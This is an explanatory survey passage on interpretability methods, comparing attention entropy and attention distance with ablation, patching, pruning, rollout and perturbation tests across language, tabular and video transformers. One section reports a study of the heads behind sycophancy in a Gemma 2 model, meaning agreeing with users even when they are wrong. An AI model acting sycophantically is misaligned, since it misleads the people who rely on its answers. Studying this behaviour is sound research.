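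*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* provides a more direct test. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend between blocks of columns. The researchers used two artificial datasets. In one, the number to predict was a × b + c, and in the other, it was the square of the sum of 50 inputs. They then ablated each head and measured how much the predictions changed, in standard deviations. Two heads in the first layer had almost equal entropy but very different effects:

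| Head in the first layer | Normalised entropy on the two datasets | Effect of ablation on the two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.22 and 0.22 | Near zero on both |
| Head 2 | 0.22 and 0.24 | 0.076 and 0.066 |

The effect of 0.076 was the largest in the experiment and about five times that of any other head on the first dataset. Focused attention is evidently not enough to make a head important.

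The paper describes selective attention as necessary for importance, but its own results contradict this. Head 1 had broad attention, with a normalised entropy of at least 0.61 in every layer for which the paper reports it. Yet ablating head 1 in the last layer changed predictions on the second dataset by 0.035, almost half of head 2's largest effect on that dataset.

Another test, activation patching, gave entropy more support. A researcher runs the model on an altered input, replaces one head's output with its output on the original input, and checks how far the prediction moves back toward the original. On the first dataset, patching head 2 had the most effect in the seventh layer (0.228), where its entropy was lowest. But patching head 0 had an equally large effect in the fourteenth layer, and that head's attention was broad in most layers. So low entropy coincided with a large patching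 effect for one head but did not predict the size of the effect across heads. Because the results come from only two artificial datasets and one model, they can disprove a general rule but can't establish one.

### A head that six attention metrics missed

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026, *Gotta Catch them all*) studied it in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, generate situations involving social pressure, and gave the Gemma model 948 of them, each with four instructions in turn. Three of the instructions described a person who agrees too readily, whether out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The fourth described a balanced person.

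The researchers scored 96 heads on six properties, including attention entropy, attention span and the length of the head's output. They also set each head's output to zero and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

None of the six properties singled out head 7 in layer 30, which Jain and colleagues call the most sycophancy-specific head in the study. Output length was one of those properties, so accounting for the size of the value vectors wouldn't have been enough to find this head. By contrast, head 12 in layer 26 had the largest shift in attention of any head under all three sycophantic instructions, but removing it barely changed the output. The researchers conclude that the shift was a consequence of sycophancy, not a cause.

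Head 7's role is less certain. Jain and colleagues identified it by a specificity ratio, the KL divergence after setting the head's output to zero divided by the KL divergence after replacing it with an average. The head's ratio was between 13 and 23, which by their definition means that the average did much less damage than zero. They interpret the ratio the opposite way, as a sign that an average can't replace the head's output. The head may mostly add a nearly constant vector that the model depends on.

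Comparing the instructions gives better evidence. Setting head 7 to zero disrupted the output under the warm-person instruction 2.34 times as much as it did on average under the other two sycophantic instructions. But 26 of the 96 heads had a ratio above 1.5, so head 7's ratio isn't unusual. The study shows that attention metrics can miss a head that ablation picks out, but it doesn't establish that this head has a special role in sycophancy.

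### Can ablation give the wrong answer?

Ablation has faults too, so a disagreement between entropy and ablation doesn't necessarily mean entropy is wrong. Kadem and Zheng discuss two main problems. First, setting a head's output to zero can give later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, which may exaggerate the head's importance. Replacing the output with an average reduces this problem. Second, other heads can compensate for a missing one. If two heads do the same job, removing just one has little effect, even though removing both has a large effect.

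Head 0 in the first layer of TabPFN could be an example of compensation. It might do something useful that other heads take over when it is missing. Since the layer has only three heads, researchers could test every combination of them with seven ablations. Compensation can't explain the large effect of head 2, because it makes a head's measured effect smaller.

The two kinds of ablation can also give different results for the same head. In the Gemma 2 study, head 1 in layer 22 had a specificity ratio of about 0.3, so replacing its output with an average disrupted the model about three times as much as setting it to zero. An average output may be wrong for nearly every input, so it isn't necessarily neutral.

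Joint ablations are hard to interpret as well. Jain and colleagues removed heads in pairs and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, using the instruction to be warm:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate KL divergences | Joint KL divergence | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 3 and 9 in layer 22 | 0.018 | 0.032 | The heads work together |
| Heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 | 0.019 | 0.004 | The heads compensate for each other |

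By Kadem and Zheng's reasoning, if two heads compensate for each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Removing heads 10 and 11 together instead did less damage than removing head 11 alone (0.011), so their effects seem to partly cancel.

The joint effect of heads 3 and 9 may not need a special explanation either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's output scores. If two heads shift the scores by the same amount, their joint divergence is therefore about twice the sum of their separate divergences when the shifts are in the same direction, and zero when they are in opposite directions. All six pairs for which Jain and colleagues give figures fall between these limits, so they are consistent with heads whose effects on the scores add up.

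An ablation is therefore worth repeating with both zeros and averages, on several tasks, and with groups of heads. One way to cover many combinations is to test random quarters of the heads, as Yang, Liu and Nie did in video transformers. A head with a small effect in a single ablation may still contribute in the intact model, but this uncertainty doesn't make low entropy evidence that a head matters.

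### Removing heads that attend alike

Pruning tests a metric on many heads at once. A researcher uses the metric to choose heads, removes them all, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Papamichalis and Ruane chose heads by the similarity of their attention, on the theory that a head with a near-duplicate is redundant. Similarity has the same limitation as entropy and distance, as does any criterion based only on attention weights.

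They compared several criteria, including Jensen–Shannon divergence (a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions), calculated with and without the sink, and the content part of the Aitchison distance. They also tried a more cautious version, comparing heads only within a layer and keeping one head of each similar pair.

The table gives the perplexity of five language models after removing 20% of their heads. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

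| Model | No pruning | Jensen–Shannon with sink | Jensen–Shannon without sink | Content distance | Jensen–Shannon with sink, same layer | Content distance, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106.3 | 104.7 | 70.6 | 448.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 616.6 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 310.8 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 1,733 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 111.5 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 34.3 | 26.9 |
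| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593.4 | 377.8 | 28.1 | 41.6 |

Every criterion did badly on at least one model. Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B by 137, and its same-layer version multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B by 143. Content distance did not cause these large increases, but it did badly on Pythia-1.4B, and its same-layer version did badly on GPT-2. Even the best criterion for Llama-3.2-1B nearly tripled the model's perplexity.

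Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that strong sinks cause the failures on the Llama models. If every head gives at least 80% of its attention to the sink, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two heads is at most 0.14 nats, so the ranking depends on very small differences.

Similar attention is also a poor guide to redundancy because two heads with identical attention weights have different value and output matrices, so they can move different information. Removing either could then hurt performance. This may help explain why pruning heads by content distance, which ignores the sink, did worse than pruning them in random order in 15 of 30 comparisons across ten models and three levels of pruning.

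The researchers looked for a way to tell in advance which criterion would suit a model. The average sink mass didn't work, since it was 0.68 for both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gave opposite results. The variation in sink mass between heads did separate the nine language models correctly. When the researchers fixed this rule and applied it to three new models, it was right for one, wrong for another and inconclusive for the third.

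Pruning is an intervention, so the resulting damage is causal evidence about the removed heads as a group. These results show that the choice of pruning metric can lead to serious damage, but they don't show which heads in the group caused it.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Attention entropy has been more successful as a predictor of errors. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged their HeadEntropy measure, which is based on Rényi entropy, over all the heads in a model and used the average to predict whether the model had answered a question correctly. Higher averages predicted an error. They tested five language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions.

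Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. HeadEntropy averaged 0.736, compared with 0.655 for asking the model how certain it was and 0.646 for the model's uncertainty about the next token. Its AUROC ranged from 0.632 for checking factual claims to 0.879 for mathematics. Other methods that needed no training did better on two of the five models.

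Training a simple classifier on each head's values raised the average score to 0.867 on questions from the same dataset. On questions from other datasets, the classifier did no better than a plain average of the values across heads. It may have learned patterns specific to one dataset, so the heads it relied on aren't necessarily important in general.

Ostmeier and colleagues attribute the result to how easily further training would change a head's attention. They hypothesise that training concentrates attention on material a model has learned well, so broad attention suggests that the answer has less support in the training data. To test this, they gave a one-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia questions at each of five training checkpoints. HeadEntropy fell more on the questions the model was learning fastest than on the others, but only by an average of 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

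The main result is good evidence that the score is predictive, because the researchers fixed its direction in advance and tested it on many combinations of model and dataset. It isn't evidence that entropy affects the answer, because they didn't change any head's entropy to see whether the answer changed. Hard questions could both broaden attention and cause more errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure omits the size of the training signal reaching each head, so the theory behind it is incomplete.

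### Would lowering entropy improve performance?

Researchers have also tried changing entropy directly. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), language models processed a long context in separate pieces. Tokens in one piece couldn't attend to those in another, but tokens in the question at the end could attend to every piece. This saves computation, although the models hadn't been trained to process text this way.

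As the number of pieces grew, performance fell and attention from the question became more diffuse. On a language-modelling task with Llama-3.1-8B, entropy and perplexity correlated at about 0.95. But the number of pieces affected both, so they could rise together even if neither caused the other.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two ways to lower entropy. The first was to put the same short text before every piece to act as a shared sink. The second was selective attention, in which the question attended only to the pieces that received the most attention, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. Both methods reduced entropy and improved performance. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B with about 8,000 tokens of context. The last column uses the best setting of selective attention for each task.

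| Task | Full attention | 64 separate pieces | 64 pieces with selective attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts planted in the context | 99.5% | 0% | 24.9% |
| Learning a task from examples | 66.0% | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 60.3% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation, but they changed more than entropy. Selective attention also removes most of the irrelevant text from the head's output, which could help regardless of the entropy. A shared sink changes the keys and values throughout the context.

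Two further results suggest that entropy isn't the whole explanation. Selective attention sometimes brought entropy below its level with full attention, but the model generally still performed worse than with full attention. Attending to fewer pieces also wasn't always better. When the model had to learn from examples, it scored 36.0% with five pieces, 28.6% with ten and 26.0% with one, presumably because a single piece contains too few examples.

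The researchers also took the keys from a run with full attention while keeping the values from the separate pieces. Outside language modelling, this didn't always beat their other methods. They conclude that the value vectors matter too, so correcting where the model attends is only part of the solution. A cleaner test of entropy would be to sharpen or flatten the attention weights without removing any text, then measure whether performance changes with entropy.

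### Predicting how long people take to read

Oh and Schuler found that attention entropy in GPT-2 can also predict how long people spend on each word of a text. Some theories of reading hold that people slow down when several earlier words compete in memory, and diffuse attention may resemble that competition.

They calculated normalised entropy over the tokens before the current one. They also measured how much a head's attention changed from one token to the next. The simplest of these measures adds up the changes in all the weights:

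Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₋₁,ⱼ|

Oh and Schuler call this a distance, but it measures how much two attention rows differ, not how far back a head attends. For example, a head that always attends to the first token has a long attention distance but a difference of zero between rows.

The data included reading times from 181 people for stories totalling 10,245 words, and eye-tracking measurements. The predictors improved on a model that already included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to GPT-2. Measures of change generally predicted better than entropy. When people revealed the text one word at a time, a difference of one standard deviation in the strongest measure of change was associated with up to 6.59 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. For eye movements, surprisal had the larger effect, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with 1.05.

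Accounting for the lengths of the value vectors improved the predictions further. This supports the idea that raw attention weights leave out useful information, even for a purpose unrelated to the model's output.

Oh and Schuler tested their predictors on held-out data, so the result shows prediction and not just correlation in one sample. It doesn't show that people read by a process like GPT-2's attention, and it provides no evidence about which heads GPT-2 needs to predict the next word.

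## Does attention distance show how far information travels?

Attention distance measures how far a head attends within one layer, but information can travel much farther through the whole model. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions. A second-layer head that attends to the previous token can therefore get information from two tokens back, and later layers can carry it farther.

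### How short steps add up

Suppose every head in a model is a previous-token head, with an attention distance of 1. After L layers, a position's vector can still contain information from L tokens back. More generally, if each layer lets a token attend to the w tokens before it, L layers can carry information across about L × w tokens.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) applies this arithmetic to a language model with 32 layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and gets a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) give the exact limit as L(W − 1), where the window W includes the current token. This limit shows only that a route exists, not whether useful information survives along it.

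### A one-token step in a long-range match

Induction heads show why a very short attention step can matter for a long-range task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks, to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels. In the text "cat 7 dog 3 owl 5 dog", for example, the right answer is "3". In the trained model, the first head attends to the previous token, so the vector at "3" also contains information about "dog". The second head can then attend from the final "dog" to "3", and the output layer turns the copied vector into a prediction.

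One layer isn't enough, because "3" and the final "dog" have nothing in common until the first head has acted. If the two occurrences of "dog" were 200 tokens apart, the first head would have a distance of 1 at the final token and the second a distance of 199. A researcher who used distance to look for long-range processing would find the second head and miss the first, although the match depends on both.

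In a simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 independent numbers. Three of them were large by the end of training, one for each head and one for the output layer. When they let only those three change, the circuit still formed, and slightly sooner.

The first head changes the key at "3", which changes where the second head attends, so the first head doesn't need to send "dog" to the end of the text. Information can therefore affect a distant position either because a later head copies it or because it changes which position a later head copies from.

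### How much of the possible range do models use?

Several researchers argue that stacked windows have a much shorter range in practice than L × w. *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, models each layer as a mixture. A position keeps a share α of its own vector through the residual connection and takes the remaining 1 − α from attention. Information from d tokens back needs at least d/w attention steps, and each step multiplies it by 1 − α, so the paper limits its influence to about

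(1 − α)^(d/w)

With α = 0.95, this falls to 1% at about 1.5 windows. The paper and MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* both conclude that extra layers don't extend the range.

However, the formula covers only one route, and a deep model has many. In a model with 32 layers, information that moves in two steps can do so in any of 496 pairs of layers. If we add up all the routes in the same model, with uniform attention inside each window, about 1% of the influence comes from beyond 1.5 windows after 8 layers and about 17% after 32. Depth therefore extends the range, but the average distance after 32 layers is still only 0.8 windows, compared with a theoretical limit of 32.

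Convolutional networks behave similarly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo et al. found that pixels' influence on a unit has a Gaussian shape, and that the area with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Pixels near the centre have many more routes to the unit than pixels at the edge.

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether language models use such routes. They gave five models a prompt with a secret code, added filler text, and asked for the code at the end. The models chose between four possible codes, so guessing would score 25%. Each model kept the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens. Once the code had dropped out of this window, a model could do better than guessing only if some later position had picked up information about the code.

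For the last column of the table, the prompt contained a statement that the code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code appeared at least 512 tokens after this statement, and then left the window too.

| Model | Code one token out of reach | Code nine tokens out of reach | Instruction and code both far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | Near chance | Near chance |
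| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% | Near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% | 62.9% |

No head could attend to the code at the final step, so attention distance at that step would not show where the answer came from. When the researchers recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removed any information they had received earlier, accuracy fell to about chance.

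In the Qwen results, information travelled less far than it could have. Eight layers with this window could reach about 4,000 tokens back, far more than the task required. The two best models were both designed with sliding windows, so they may have learned to pass information along, but the five models differ in many other ways. The test also discards the first token, which many heads use as a sink, so some of the decline at longer distances may come from disturbed attention instead of lost information.

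### Local heads in video transformers

Yang and colleagues compare short-range and long-range heads most directly. Their main model was V-JEPA, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. Short attention distances, both across the picture and in time, were among the best predictors of a head's importance, but even predictions from seven properties were weak, with a correlation of 0.28 between the predicted and actual rankings.

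To study range, they ranked the heads by spatial distance and kept either the 192 with the shortest distances or the 192 with the longest. They then changed the token at the centre of the input slightly, by 2% of the length of its vector. They made the change in four directions, forwards and backwards, and measured the response at every other token i:

response = ‖Fᵢ⁺ − Fᵢ⁻‖ / 2ε

Here Fᵢ⁺ and Fᵢ⁻ are the token's vectors after the forward and backward changes, and ε is the size of the change. The researchers averaged the responses over 174 videos and compared the two halves at the 52 tokens on the border of the picture's 14-by-14 grid of patches.

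In the early layers, the long-distance heads responded more strongly at the border, as their attention distances would suggest. In deeper layers, the short-distance heads caught up and then responded more strongly, which shows that short-distance attention can carry a signal across the whole picture. By the last layer, the effect of the change had also spread to other moments in the video.

It is less clear from the comparison which half is better at carrying signals far. The model with only long-distance heads responded more weakly overall, so it may have been less sensitive to any change. Dividing the response at the border by the response near the centre would separate range from overall sensitivity.

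The researchers also removed heads and retrained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of action. Removing the 96 heads with the shortest spatial distances lowered accuracy by 43.6 percentage points, or 122 of the 280 test videos. Removing the 96 heads with the highest individual importance scores lowered it by 34.3 points, or 96 videos. The two sets of heads overlapped only partly, so the scores for single heads underestimated the combined effect of the local heads.

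Yang and colleagues link this loss to the way local steps combine across layers, but there are at least two other possible reasons. Local heads may compensate for each other until most of them are gone. They are also more common in the middle layers, so removing them may nearly shut down attention in a few layers. A useful control would remove the same number of heads from each layer, chosen without regard to distance.

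In a further test, they replaced the removed heads with fixed local kernels. Each kernel used the head's average weight at each displacement in space and time, so the weights were the same for every video. The value vectors still came from the current video.

This recovered 56% of the loss for the spatially local heads, leaving a loss of about 19 points, but only 27% for the heads with the highest importance scores, leaving about 25 points. It recovered 75% for the 96 heads with the shortest distances in time. Much of what local heads do therefore seems to depend on fixed positions, as in a convolutional network.

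The perturbation and kernel results come from V-JEPA alone. In two of three other video models, removing the most spatially local quarter of heads hurt action recognition more than removing the most important quarter. In the third, it hurt about as much. All the tasks were small, and a linear classifier used the average of all output tokens. Because this average already combines information from the whole picture, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that individual tokens lacked distant information.

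Physical reasoning offers a more specific test, because it requires a model to follow objects over time. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that very local heads appear alongside long-range ones about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. They suppressed local attention in those layers only, and measured how well simple classifiers could read three things from the model:

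| Local attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible event | Object in a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over shorter ranges | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Without local attention in time, the model's accuracy on impossible events, such as an object that vanishes, fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while its object recognition changed little. The model evidently builds information about whole trajectories partly from short steps.

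### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout estimates range across layers by multiplying the attention matrices together. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer l to get one matrix Aₗ and allow for the residual connection by mixing it equally with the identity matrix I:

Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L … Â₂ Â₁

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to position i after L layers. Applying the distance formula to these rows gives an attention distance for the whole stack. If all heads in a 12-layer model are previous-token heads, this distance is 6 tokens, because information moves one token in half of the layers on average.

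That figure depends heavily on the equal mixture. If positions kept 95% of their own vector in each layer, as in the *LT2* example, the distance would be 0.6 tokens. The actual share varies between layers and models. Raghu and colleagues found that a patch's own content remained dominant in the later layers of vision transformers.

Rollout also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses information that changes where a later head attends. For "cat 7 dog 3 owl 5 dog", it gives 25% each to the final "dog", the "5" before it, the "3" and the earlier "dog", even though the "5" plays no part in the answer. The 25% for the earlier "dog" also doesn't show that replacing that word would make the second head lose its target.

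Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. An algorithm then finds the largest total flow that could pass from a position back to each input token. Rollout instead divides the information in proportion to the weights.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow, but only 0.29 with raw attention. On a second model, DistilBERT, they used gradients as the comparison instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. The good results on one small model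 therefore don't show that either method reliably measures range.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the tests for using the model itself to determine which tokens matter, and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. It also leaves attention flow out of its experiments because of the computation required. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length makes flow take about 16 times as long.

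Both methods are biased towards early tokens in models with a causal mask, because more positions can attend to them. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. If every layer gives 80% of its attention to the first token, rollout over 12 layers assigns that token 99.8% of the total, even if its value vectors are close to zero. Value-weighted attention would reduce this error, but both methods would still leave out the feed-forward networks.

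### Gradients and perturbation tests

Effective receptive fields, which Raghu and colleagues measured in vision transformers, avoid these assumptions about attention because they use the whole network. They come from the gradient of the vector hᵢ at position i with respect to each input xⱼ:

influence of j on i = ‖∂hᵢ / ∂xⱼ‖

The gradient takes into account the value vectors, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose an induction head gives 99.9% of its attention to the correct token. Slightly changing the earlier copy of the current token hardly affects that weight, so the part of the gradient that passes through the weight is close to zero, even though replacing the earlier copy altogether would break the match.

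Perturbation tests with larger changes can detect this. The researcher replaces a token and records which positions change, and how much. Replacing it with an "unknown" token or random noise may disturb the model in ways that ordinary text wouldn't. Exchanging one plausible word for another is usually safer, but the result then applies only to the difference between those two words. If two distant tokens contain the same information, changing just one may have no effect.

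A response at a distant position also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Yang and colleagues measured changes in vectors, and later layers or the classifier may ignore some of those changes. Asking the model for a distant fact, as DeLise and Cromelin did, gives better evidence of use, though this test can miss information that the model holds but can't use to answer the question.

### When a large distance overstates the range

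A head can also have a large attention distance when the model uses no distant information. The head may be attending to a sink, the distant value vectors may be very short, or later layers may not use the head's output.

Without a causal mask, a head that attends to a distant token may retrieve information that came from nearby. Suppose a patch on the right of a picture attends to one on the left in the first layer, and the left patch attends back in the second. Both attention distances are long, but the left patch may only recover information about its own surroundings. A causal mask prevents this, because the vector at an earlier position can contain information only from that position or earlier ones.

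To check whether a language model needs long-range attention, a researcher can block all attention beyond a set distance and see whether the model's predictions get worse. The first few tokens should stay available, because removing an attention sink can damage the predictions by itself. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes a method that keeps one to four of these tokens alongside a sliding window and recovers part of the quality of full attention.

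Blocking direct attention to distant tokens doesn't stop their information from arriving in shorter steps through the positions in between, so the researcher should also try replacing those tokens while the block is in place. If the output changes, their information must be arriving indirectly.
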